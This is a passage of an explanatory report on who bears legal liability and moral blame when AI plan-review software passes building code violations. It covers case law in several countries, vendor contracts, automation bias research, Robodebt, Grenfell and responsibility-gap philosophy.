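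Kelley listed 13 states that had rejected the public duty doctrine by 2014. One was North Dakota, whose Supreme Court held a city responsible in 2004 for approving an unsafe foundation. But the list overstates how easy it is to sue a city. It includes Florida, whose Supreme Court held in 1985 that cities owe owners no duty of care when they enforce building codes. It also includes Iowa, whose Supreme Court reaffirmed the doctrine in 2018. California protects cities by statute from claims over negligent inspections.

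Cities sometimes pay anyway. In 2020 Oakland agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $32.7 million over the Ghost Ship warehouse fire, which had killed 36 people. Individual officials are even less likely to pay than cities. Under the International Building Code, an official who acts in good faith and without malice isn't personally liable, and the city has to provide the legal defense. Losing their job is a more realistic risk. Kelley describes a Washington inspector who was fired after missing many defects in a foundation, while the homeowner's claim against the county failed.

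### The city in Canada

If the building were in Ontario, the family could probably sue the city. The leading case is *Kamloops v. Nielsen* (1984). Inspectors in Kamloops, British Columbia, found that a house had inadequate foundations and ordered the work to stop. The owner, a city alderman, went ahead, and the city didn't enforce its order. When a later buyer discovered the problem, the Supreme Court of Canada made the city pay a quarter of the loss.

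*Ingles v. Tutkaluk* (2000) is closer to a failed AI check. A Toronto contractor strengthened the foundations under a basement before getting a permit, and had covered the work by the time an inspector came. The inspector accepted the contractor's word that the work was sound and didn't find a way to check it. The Supreme Court held that the city had been negligent. A city must inspect as a reasonably careful inspector would, though it doesn't have to find every hidden defect. A family's lawyer could compare an official who accepted the software's pass on a stairway wall with the inspector who accepted the contractor's word.

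The city can also have to pay for other people's mistakes. According to an account on aaron.ca, the judgment in *Ingles* was for C$42,016 against the contractor and C$7,352 against the city, but the city had to cover the contractor's share too. Under Ontario law, the victim can collect the whole sum from any of the parties at fault, who then have to divide the cost among themselves. Suppose a court sets the family's loss at C$3 million and puts 70% of the fault on the architect and 30% on the city. If the architect has C$1 million of insurance and nothing else, the city has to pay the other C$2 million, more than double its own share of C$900,000.

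Ontario cities can't avoid their duty to inspect by waiting for a request. BLG's *Ontario Court of Appeal* (2022) reports a ruling that a township must inspect a building after granting a permit, even if the permit holder never asks. Ontario protects officials from personal liability when they act in good faith, but their city is still liable. The City of Kingston has promised that qualified staff will always check applications before final approval, so after a fire the family would want to know who checked the wall and how.

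A council's decision to buy the software would probably be protected from a negligence claim. In *Nelson v. Marchi* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that courts shouldn't second-guess genuine policy choices, such as how a council divides its budget. That protection doesn't cover how staff use the software on a particular building, because that isn't a policy choice.

Liability rules vary by province. In British Columbia, the duty applies only "absent limiting language in bylaws", according to Young Anderson's *Building Regulation and Inspection*. The province also protects a city that approves defective plans if a registered architect or engineer certified them and the city stated in writing that it was relying on the certificate. A city that relied on a vendor's software instead of a certificate would lose that protection, because the software has no such registration.

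The duty is also much narrower for people who lose money because a city is too strict. Mondaq's *The BC Court of Appeal Considers Whether a Statutory Body Owes Individuals* describes a couple who claimed that a district's misreading of the building code cost them money. The court held in 2022 that the district owed them no duty of care. An applicant who redesigns a building because of an unnecessary flag would probably lose for the same reason. Canadian cities therefore have a legal reason to prefer unnecessary flags to missed violations, a reason that American cities with immunity mostly lack.

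### The council in England

England used to have a rule like Canada's, but the House of Lords abolished it in *Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1990). The council had no staff qualified to assess the concrete foundation of a new house, so it consulted engineers, who wrongly advised that the design was sound, and the council approved it. Cracks appeared from 1981, and the owner sold the house for £30,000, when it would have been worth £65,000 undamaged. The Lords held that the council owed him no duty to prevent that loss. A council that relied on an AI system because it lacked engineers would be in much the same position.

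But nobody was hurt in *Murphy*, and Lord Mackay expressly left open whether a council could be liable for an injury. According to Estates Gazette, a builder would be liable for an injury caused by poor construction, and an architect probably would be liable for one caused by faulty design, but the council might not be liable in either case. Simmons & Simmons' *Building control and duty of care* (2018) found no sign that anyone had brought an injury claim against building control, and called the point "largely untested".

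Later cases give some support to each side. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal let an injured passenger sue the inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly. That decision would help the resident's family. The council would be helped by *Poole v GN* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that a public body doesn't owe a duty of care simply because it has the power to prevent harm. The main civil claims over the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire were settled, so they didn't resolve the question.

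Developers in England can hire a private inspector instead of using the council. In 2019 the Court of Appeal held in *Herons Court v Heronslea* that such inspectors aren't covered by the Defective Premises Act, which makes people who build or design homes liable if the homes aren't fit to live in. The court reasoned that an inspector checks a building and doesn't help to create it, and an AI vendor could make the same argument.

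### The visitor who couldn't get in

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, whoever owns, leases or operates the café is liable for a door that broke the standards when it was new. The visitor can prove his case by measuring the door, and he doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. But a private lawsuit under this part of the Act can get him only a court order to widen the door and the cost of a lawyer. Damages are available only through a Justice Department case or under state law. California law provides at least $4,000 for each violation, and Washington State allows the visitor to recover his actual losses.

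Courts disagree about whether the Act applies to architects. A federal court in Minnesota held in 1997 that it can apply to them. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose region includes Washington State, held in *Lonberg v. Sanborn Theatres* (2001) that it doesn't apply, because architects don't own, lease or operate the buildings they design.

The Fair Housing Act applies to more people. It requires accessible doors and shared areas in new buildings with four or more dwellings, and courts have held developers, builders and architects liable for breaking it. It also allows damages, but claims must be brought within two years. In *Garcia v. Brockway* (2008), the Ninth Circuit decided that this period begins when the building is finished, on the date of the last certificate of occupancy. This building opened three years ago, so the visitor's claim is too late. If he lived elsewhere, he might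 still be in time, because some courts count the two years from when a disabled person encounters the barrier.

Official approval of the plans isn't a defense. The Fair Housing Act lets local governments review designs for accessibility, but provides that their determinations "shall not be conclusive in enforcement proceedings". Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, the Justice Department can certify that a state's code is as strict as the federal standards. Following a certified code is then evidence of compliance, though an opponent can rebut it. That wouldn't help here, since the door broke the code too. Florida League of Cities' *Buyers Guide AI Tools for Building Permitting* (2026) lists a product that checks plans against both Acts, but a pass from software can hardly protect an owner better than an official's approval.

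The city probably isn't liable to the visitor. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers a city's own services, and in 2012 a federal appeals court held that New York's taxi regulator hadn't violated the Act by licensing cabs that wheelchair users couldn't use. Issuing a permit for an inaccessible café looks similar.

An owner also can't easily pass the cost to somebody else. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton* (2010), an apartment company had settled with disability groups and then tried to recover its costs from its architect. The Fourth Circuit refused, because an owner who could shift the whole cost would have less reason to make sure buildings were accessible. The same reasoning could stop an owner from recovering the whole cost from a software vendor.

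In England, the visitor's claim would be against the café under the Equality Act, and a court could award compensation for injured feelings. A service provider whose door meets the official design standard generally doesn't have to alter it for ten years, but approval by building control isn't enough if the door falls short of that standard. In Ontario, the visitor could go to the province's human rights tribunal. The Ontario Human Rights Commission has long maintained that complying with the building code is no defense to a discrimination claim.

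### Vendor contracts

Vendors have tried to avoid this liability. CivicPlus' *CodeComply* sets out the terms for a plan-checking tool that American cities can buy. The tool assesses escape routes, fire protection and accessibility, but the vendor accepts no liability for violations the tool misses, or for any death, injury or fine that follows. The city "assumes all risk" of using it for life safety. Any promise in the main contract to cover the city's losses doesn't apply to the tool's results.

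The city must also have qualified staff review, verify and approve all of those results, including the passes, before acting on them. An official who trusted the pass on the one-hour wall would therefore have broken the city's agreement with the vendor, and the family could use the same terms as evidence that the city had been warned in writing. But if staff verified every pass, they would be doing most of the plan review themselves, and the tool would save them little time.

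A city can negotiate better terms. In July 2026, Everett, a city north of Seattle, signed a contract for up to two years with the permitting software company Govstream. The record of the City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026) lists its total value as $460,000. Govstream promises to work in a "professional and workmanlike manner", but not that its software is free of errors or will produce any particular result. It agrees to carry insurance and to cover the city's losses if Govstream is grossly negligent or seriously breaches the contract. The city gave up claims for indirect losses in most cases, though the clause sets no overall dollar cap.

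Other parts of the deal favor the company. If a user of the service brings a claim over inaccurate information, "improper permitting guidance" or anything the AI wrote, the City of Everett has to cover the company's losses. If a homeowner sued Govstream over bad advice, other Everett taxpayers could end up paying the damages. Disputes between the city and the company go to arbitration, so the public might never learn how often the software had failed.

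A decent argument for such terms is that a small company that had to insure every building it checked would charge far more or leave the market. The value of one statistical life, $14.2 million, is about 31 times what Everett will pay over the whole contract, and CivicPlus states that its fees reflect who carries the risk. But the vendor is the only party that can fix a fault for every city at once. If it never pays for missed violations, its main incentive to reduce them is to protect its reputation, and that incentive depends on cities publishing the errors.

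Florida lets developers pay a private firm of human reviewers to check plans in place of the city, but the firm must carry at least $1 million of professional liability insurance for each claim.

### Suing the vendor directly

These contracts bind the city and the vendor, not the dead resident's family. Many American courts accept that a company can owe a duty to people outside the contract if it takes on work that it should know protects them from physical harm. A vendor that checks stairway walls fits that description fairly well. It would answer that the danger was already in the drawings, that its terms required a human check, and that it made no decisions. Clariti's *City of Denver Selects CivCheck to Improve Permitting Efficiency* emphasizes that Denver's professionals retain responsibility for final approvals and interpretations of the code, which also helps the vendor's legal defense.

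The family could instead claim that the software was a defective product, which in some states would spare them from proving carelessness. American courts have struggled to decide when information counts as a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two readers of a mushroom guide who had eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. It held that the guide wasn't a product, but it distinguished books of ideas from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products. An AI system that labels a wall as compliant is arguably more like a chart. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a chatbot proceed, but that was an early ruling about a very different kind of software.

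A visitor who can't get through a café's door has a weaker claim against the vendor of the plan-checking software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California court held in 2024 that a company selling hiring software could be liable for discrimination as an agent of the employers who used it. But those employers were themselves subject to discrimination law, whereas a plan-checking vendor acts for a city that probably isn't liable for the café's door.

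### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Free open-source software developed outside a business is exempt.

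If the building were in the Netherlands, the family would have to prove that the software was defective and contributed to the death, but not that the vendor had been careless. A court could order the vendor to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if the vendor refused. If the technology made the case excessively hard to prove, the family might only have to show that a defect or its link to the death was likely. The vendor couldn't rely on a disclaimer in its contract with the city. It couldn't reduce what it owed the family by pointing out that the official should have caught the mistake, although it might recover some of the money from the city afterwards.

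The vendor still has some good arguments under the directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and it isn't obvious that they can expect plan-checking software to catch everything when a human makes the final decision. The directive's preamble also excludes information as such. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A vendor could argue that a wrong "pass" is also only inaccurate information. The stronger argument is probably that software that misreads a drawing has malfunctioned, but no court has had the chance to decide.

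Claims under the directive generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, which is much shorter than the life of an apartment building, though a substantial update can restart the period. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination by itself, so it gives the visitor no claim for being excluded.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might also have helped the visitor. It would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI when somebody was at fault, and it wasn't limited to physical harm. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a link between a defendant's fault and the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and completed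 the withdrawal that October. The visitor would now have to rely on national equality and negligence laws.

### Robodebt

All these claims involve one building. A badly configured checking system could approve the same one-hour wall in hundreds of buildings. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an automated public system repeats one mistake on that scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to demand money back from people who had received welfare payments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they earned nothing. People then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old.

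The method was simple arithmetic, not AI, and it was unlawful because benefits depended on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. The government conceded this in a test case in November 2019. According to the Federal Court, the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. In June 2021 the court approved a class action settlement in which the government agreed to cancel the debts, refund the money and pay a further A$112 million, including legal costs. That further payment was less than A$300 a person.

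In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called the scheme "crude and cruel". It found that officials had ignored or concealed doubts about whether the scheme was legal, and it heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The victims' lawyers used the new evidence to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

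Taxpayers funded the compensation, and the consequences for individuals were much smaller. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of departments, had broken the code of conduct 97 times. It could not penalise those who had already left. The royal commission had also referred six people to the national anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate them but reversed that decision in February 2025.

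The victims of Robodebt obtained a settlement partly because the government had taken money it had no right to, and a court can order a refund without deciding whether anyone owed a duty of care. The judge who approved the first settlement thought the victims' negligence claim was weak. A family that loses someone in a fire has no money to reclaim, so it would have to rely on a negligence claim. The Australian government was also never likely to avoid liability by blaming the software, and neither was the American government when it blamed ChatGPT for its choice of humanities grants.

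### Who would probably pay

The table assumes that the architect was careless, that the wall contributed to the death, and that the builder followed the drawings.

| Place | Who pays for the death | Whether the city pays too | Whether the AI vendor pays | Who answers to the visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State | Architect's insurer, perhaps the owner's | Probably not, unless it knew of the violation. Untested for an unread AI flag | Untested | Café's owner or operator |
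| North Dakota | Architect's insurer, perhaps the owner's | Possibly | Untested | Café's owner or operator, perhaps also the architect and builder |
| Ontario | Architect's insurer and the city | Probably, and possibly the architect's share as well. Untested for reliance on AI | Untested | Café |
| England | Architect's insurer | Untested for deaths and injuries | Untested | Café |
| EU countries | Architect's insurer, under national law | Depends on the country | Possibly, under the new directive. Untested | Depends on the country |

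## Whether human review leaves someone to blame

An architect's insurer can compensate a dead resident's family without anyone settling who deserves blame. A city that uses AI plan review seems able to identify who does, because it promises that its staff make every final decision. If they approve a dangerous wall, a staff member's name is on the approval.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, following Aristotle. The person must have had control over what happened and must have known what they were doing. Ignorance is an excuse only if it was reasonable. For example, a driver who ignored a warning light for a month can't be excused for not knowing that his brakes were worn.

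The official who approved the six-story building, with its one-hour wall around the only stairway, had legal control, since officials can refuse permits. In practice, an official can refuse only over a fault that somebody finds. If there were 400 items to check in the plans and the city allowed three hours, the official had 27 seconds for each.

Knowledge is the harder condition. The official didn't know that the wall was wrong, but perhaps should have known better than to trust the software. On the figures from Seattle's pilot, about 7% to 9% of CivCheck's passes were wrong, depending on how many corrections the reviewers required, or roughly 1.4 wrong passes per application. An official who had read the pilot report would have known that the plans probably contained a fault the software had missed, but not where it was. The head of the department could have known the same thing, and had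 set the three hours.

### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead them to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem the machine didn't flag, such as a faulty wall that the software passed.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. These students responded correctly to 59% of the events the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

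Experiments on public decisions have given less alarming results. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to decide which teacher's contract a school shouldn't renew. Participants saw a prediction of how well the teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Two further experiments, with 904 participants and then with 1,345 civil servants, gave the same result.

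This is only partly reassuring, because a reviewer who trusted software and colleagues equally, but trusted both too much, would show no bias on that test. In the second experiment, people also followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants didn't do this, and the researchers suspect that a scandal shortly before the study had made them careful. The Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. A similarly biased plan reviewer might be too quick to accept a flag against a builder they distrust, or a pass for one they like.

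The results also depend on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays small sums for quick tasks, to judge things they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. Plan reviewers are experts doing their own work, so they should be less prone to automation bias than the most quoted experiments suggest.

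Reviewers may still miss an AI system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Mammograms are harder to read than wall schedules, but these were specialists looking at the kind of image they see every day.

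Planting errors is what makes that study informative. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. Agreement is hard to interpret by itself, since a careful person should nearly always agree with a system that is nearly always right. (Seattle's pilot had a similar problem when it counted its reviewers' silence as agreement.)

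The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they held a favorable view of AI. In plan review, overruling a pass takes extra work because the reviewer has to write a correction, cite the code and perhaps argue with the architect.

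The best evidence in favor of human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a computer-generated risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had just spoken to the caller, so they knew things the score left out. A plan reviewer can also check an AI system's result against the drawings, but only by opening them.

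As software improves, its mistakes become rarer and reviewers find it harder to stay alert for them. Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each pass. If one pass in 12 is wrong, roughly the rate in Seattle, an attentive reviewer finds a mistake about every 24 minutes. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the gap grows to about 33 hours, a full working week, and very few people can stay attentive that long. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The public is still much better off with the better software because fewer faults reach a building, but it becomes less fair to blame the reviewer for those that do.

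### Where the blame goes

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Another 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none of the seven defines that word.

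Green argues that these policies do harm because people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, yet the promise that they will makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, that promise also draws attention to the employee who was supposed to catch the error, rather than to the managers who bought the system and the company that sold it. An agency can promote its software as more accurate than its staff while citing review by those same staff as the safeguard against the software's errors.

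His clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An investigator who treats such a match as proof has behaved badly, but so has whoever gave investigators the system.

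Some of Green's evidence transfers poorly to buildings. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and nobody can check a prediction by looking more closely, whereas a reviewer can see that a wall schedule specifies a one-hour fire rating instead of a two-hour one. His argument about blame transfers better because it doesn't depend on reviewers being bad at their jobs. Green says that even if human oversight worked well, it would still let agency leaders and vendors off too lightly. The CivicPlus terms described earlier, which require city staff to verify every result, fit his account closely.

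The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with little real control over an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots a few minutes to understand a situation they had little practice handling because of automation. Much of the public discussion was about pilot error.

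A 2018 death in Arizona is less clear-cut. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had some control and gave it up. An operator who serves as a crumple zone can be at fault and still be the only person who faces any consequences.

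A plan reviewer has days rather than seconds to decide, so Elish's account applies to plan review only if the city leaves reviewers too little time, which it can easily do by giving them too much work.

### What European law requires of the human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has applied since May 25, 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorizes. European regulators have advised that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and Britain's regulator that a decision doesn't escape the rule because somebody "rubberstamped" it, as Green reports. (Britain has since replaced its version of the article with looser rules,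 and the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's version in November 2025.)

The EU's Court of Justice strengthened Article 22 in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score when it refuses a loan. By the same reasoning, a city whose officials nearly always followed the software might have automated its decisions without meaning to.

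But the article protects the person the decision is about, who could be a homeowner whose application the software failed. It probably doesn't help a development company, since the GDPR protects only human beings, and it doesn't help a tenant who moves in three years later and dies because the software passed an unsafe wall. The law gives much more protection against software flagging problems that aren't there than against software missing real ones.

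The current text of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Older studies that Green cites had already found that training people to be aware of a bias doesn't remove it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that because the Act puts this duty on suppliers, it does too little about design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Even if a supplier puts a warning on the screen, the city still decides how many applications each reviewer gets.

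Organizations that use a high-risk system must themselves make sure that the people who oversee it have the necessary competence, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act also requires training, authority and "necessary support". It doesn't mention time, although a lawyer could argue that support includes it.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as elevators. Public authorities that already use a high-risk system have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

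Even then, these rules, Europe's most detailed on human oversight, probably won't cover software that reviews building plans. The summary of the high-risk list in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes areas such as recruitment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, but doesn't mention building permits. The preamble to the 2026 regulation gives tools for assessing permit applications as an example of AI that can be biased without being in the high-risk class. If a tool were on the list, keeping a human involved wouldn't take it off, according to the summary of draft guidelines in datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*.

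### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that better oversight rules can't solve the problem. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should apparently be responsible, although nobody meets the conditions for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

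1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
2. A system that learns from examples can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict or control.
3. The system itself can't be to blame. (Sparrow's reason is that nobody can punish it.)
4. So when such behavior causes a harm, nobody is to blame for it.

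Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that its usual ideas about responsibility don't cover them. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use the weapons, because a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths.

Suppose the vendor's software learned to recognize walls from thousands of old drawings, and misread an unusual hatching pattern on the stairway wall as a two-hour fire rating. The vendor's engineers never anticipated that pattern, and the official had only 27 seconds to check it. Punishing the software would be pointless, so the argument seems to hold.

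But the architect who drew the wrong wall may still be to blame for the death, even if nobody is to blame for failing to catch the fault. Software can miss only a fault that is already in the plans, so every missed correction follows an earlier mistake. The gap in responsibility would be wider if the architect had let another AI system design the stairway, or if the code had been so unclear that a competent architect could have read it as requiring only a one-hour fire rating.

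The second premise is also weaker than it looks. The engineers could certainly have predicted that some misreadings would occur, even if they couldn't have predicted this one. Someone whose dog has bitten two people is still to blame for leaving the gate open, despite not knowing when it will bite a third. A vendor that knows its software passes faulty items, or a city that has read a pilot report, is in much the same position. They should have known the error rate, and they controlled whether to rely on the software at that rate.

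That reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose the vendor tested thoroughly, the city published the results, and the council decided after a public debate that the remaining risk was worth the faster permits. If a resident then dies because of a rare misreading, it isn't clear that any of them did wrong. This may be a gap in responsibility, or it may just be bad luck of the kind that building codes have always accepted. Every code leaves some risk of fire, and few people would blame a council for each death under a reasonable rule.

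### Replies to the argument

Helen Nissenbaum had explained how responsibility gets lost around computers before Matthias wrote. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), she blames habits and institutions rather than any mystery in the machines. Many people contribute to a system, so each can blame another. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable and therefore as nobody's fault, users blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, partly because of software errors. Nissenbaum proposed holding producers to a standard of care and making them liable for harm.

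Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that the gap appears only if we think of responsibility too narrowly. Blame for a deliberate or careless act is just one of several ways people hold each other responsible. The head of a building department who made no mistake can still explain to the dead resident's family what happened and make sure the software can't repeat it. This is persuasive about answerability, but a parent might reply that an explanation from a blameless official isn't what they were asking for.

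In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that there are four gaps rather than one, and that they need different remedies. The four gaps might look like this in the fire.

| Gap | In the fire | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody can fairly take the blame for passing the wall | Give a named reviewer the duty and the time to check stairway walls |
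| Moral accountability | The official can't explain, even privately, why the pass seemed good enough | Have the software show which part of the drawing each pass relies on |
| Public accountability | The city can't tell the family how the plans got through | Keep records of every check, and let the public see them |
| Active responsibility | The vendor's engineers don't regard preventing fires as part of their job | Send every serious missed correction back to them |

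Most of these remedies are ordinary administrative measures, and a city could adopt them without settling any philosophical question. It could also adopt some without the others. For example, it could publish detailed records of a case in which nobody had looked at the wall.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher suggests that some responsibility gaps might be good for us. He considers decisions in which every option wrongs somebody, such as which patient gets the last ventilator. Whoever decides feels guilt and takes blame that they only partly deserve. Handing some of these choices to a machine might spare people this, although Danaher accepts that doing so has drawbacks.

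Passing a one-hour wall isn't a tragic choice, because there was a right answer and the software got it wrong. Danaher's argument applies better to the choice of rules. A housing agency that can afford either a second stairway or an elevator has to leave some residents less safe or others unable to reach an upper floor. But this is a public decision, and the residents who lose out are entitled to a reason from someone they can vote out. If a machine made the choice, an official might feel less guilty, but a resident who can't get upstairs would have nobody to argue with.

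### Grenfell Tower

Even without AI, responsibility can be spread across so many people that it is hard to say who is to blame. On June 14, 2017, a fire started in a fourth-floor kitchen in Grenfell Tower, a public housing block in west London. It spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding, which contractors had added in a recent refurbishment, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, concluded that all of the deaths were "avoidable", according to The Week's *A timeline of Grenfell*.

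The report held many parties responsible. It found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made the cladding materials, according to the Associated Press' *Police say dozens of people and organizations could be charged over deadly* (2026). It also held the architects, the main contractor, the cladding subcontractor and the fire engineers seriously responsible. Those who chose the materials each thought somebody else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe. The government had known for years that such cladding could be dangerous and had done too little about it.

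The inquiry also criticized the local council's building control department, which failed in its legal duty to ensure that the design met the regulations. The surveyor who handled the project was overworked and inadequately trained, and he understood little about the risk the panels posed. No software had misled him, but certificates from outside bodies made the products look safer than they were, and people later in the process relied on them. Such a certificate, like a pass from a plan-checking system, gives a busy person a reason to stop looking.

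Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, a phrase from Dennis Thompson (1980). When many people contribute to a harm, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for it, and each contribution may look small. Grenfell isn't a responsibility gap, though, because the inquiry found many people and organizations at fault. The difficulty has been proving who did what, deciding how much each is to blame, and doing both while the bereaved are still alive.

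The criminal case shows how slow that is. Police examined the roles of more than 15,000 people and 700 organizations and gathered 165 million electronic files. On September 30, 2026, more than nine years after the fire, they announced that they had sent prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 organizations, according to Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire*. The possible offenses include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office. Prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge anyone, according to UKNIP's *Grenfell investigation*. They have promised to decide before the fire's tenth anniversary, in June 2027. The files cover the council and the housing ministry, but the ministry, unlike the council, is immune from prosecution.

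An AI checker would add another company to the list, one that disclaims responsibility in its contract. It would also give everyone else a new reason to think that someone or something had already checked.

The most serious change is that checks may stop being independent. Suppose the architect's office misses one in six of the faults in its drawings, and the city's reviewer independently misses one in six. About one fault in 36 gets past both. If both rely on the same software, and it misses one in six, the city's reviewer finds no faults that the architect missed. One fault in six then reaches the building, six times as many as before, although there still appear to be two checks. Seattle wants applicants to use the tool before they apply, which will improve many plans, but the city's reviewers then need to look for what the software tends to miss.

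AI could also make it easier to establish who was at fault. A checking system can record which version of the drawings it checked, its result, who opened that result and for how long. At Grenfell, investigators had to reconstruct much of this from emails and memories. But such a log contains far more about the reviewer than about the manager who set the workload, so it could make the reviewer look like the main cause.

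### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

The conditions for blame suggest that a city should give its reviewers knowledge and control before holding them responsible for what they sign. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a very similar standard called tracing, which requires that a system's behavior lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it. A job title doesn't give a reviewer knowledge or control, so the city has to provide them in other ways.

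Time is the easiest to measure and probably the easiest to cut. At two minutes an item, 400 items take more than 13 hours. A reviewer with three hours can check 90 of them, and the city should decide which 90, starting with the ones that could kill somebody. Time pressure and complicated tasks also appear to increase overreliance on software, according to studies cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Denver bought its plan-checking software while cutting its planning department by about a fifth, so the hours the software saves may not be available for review.

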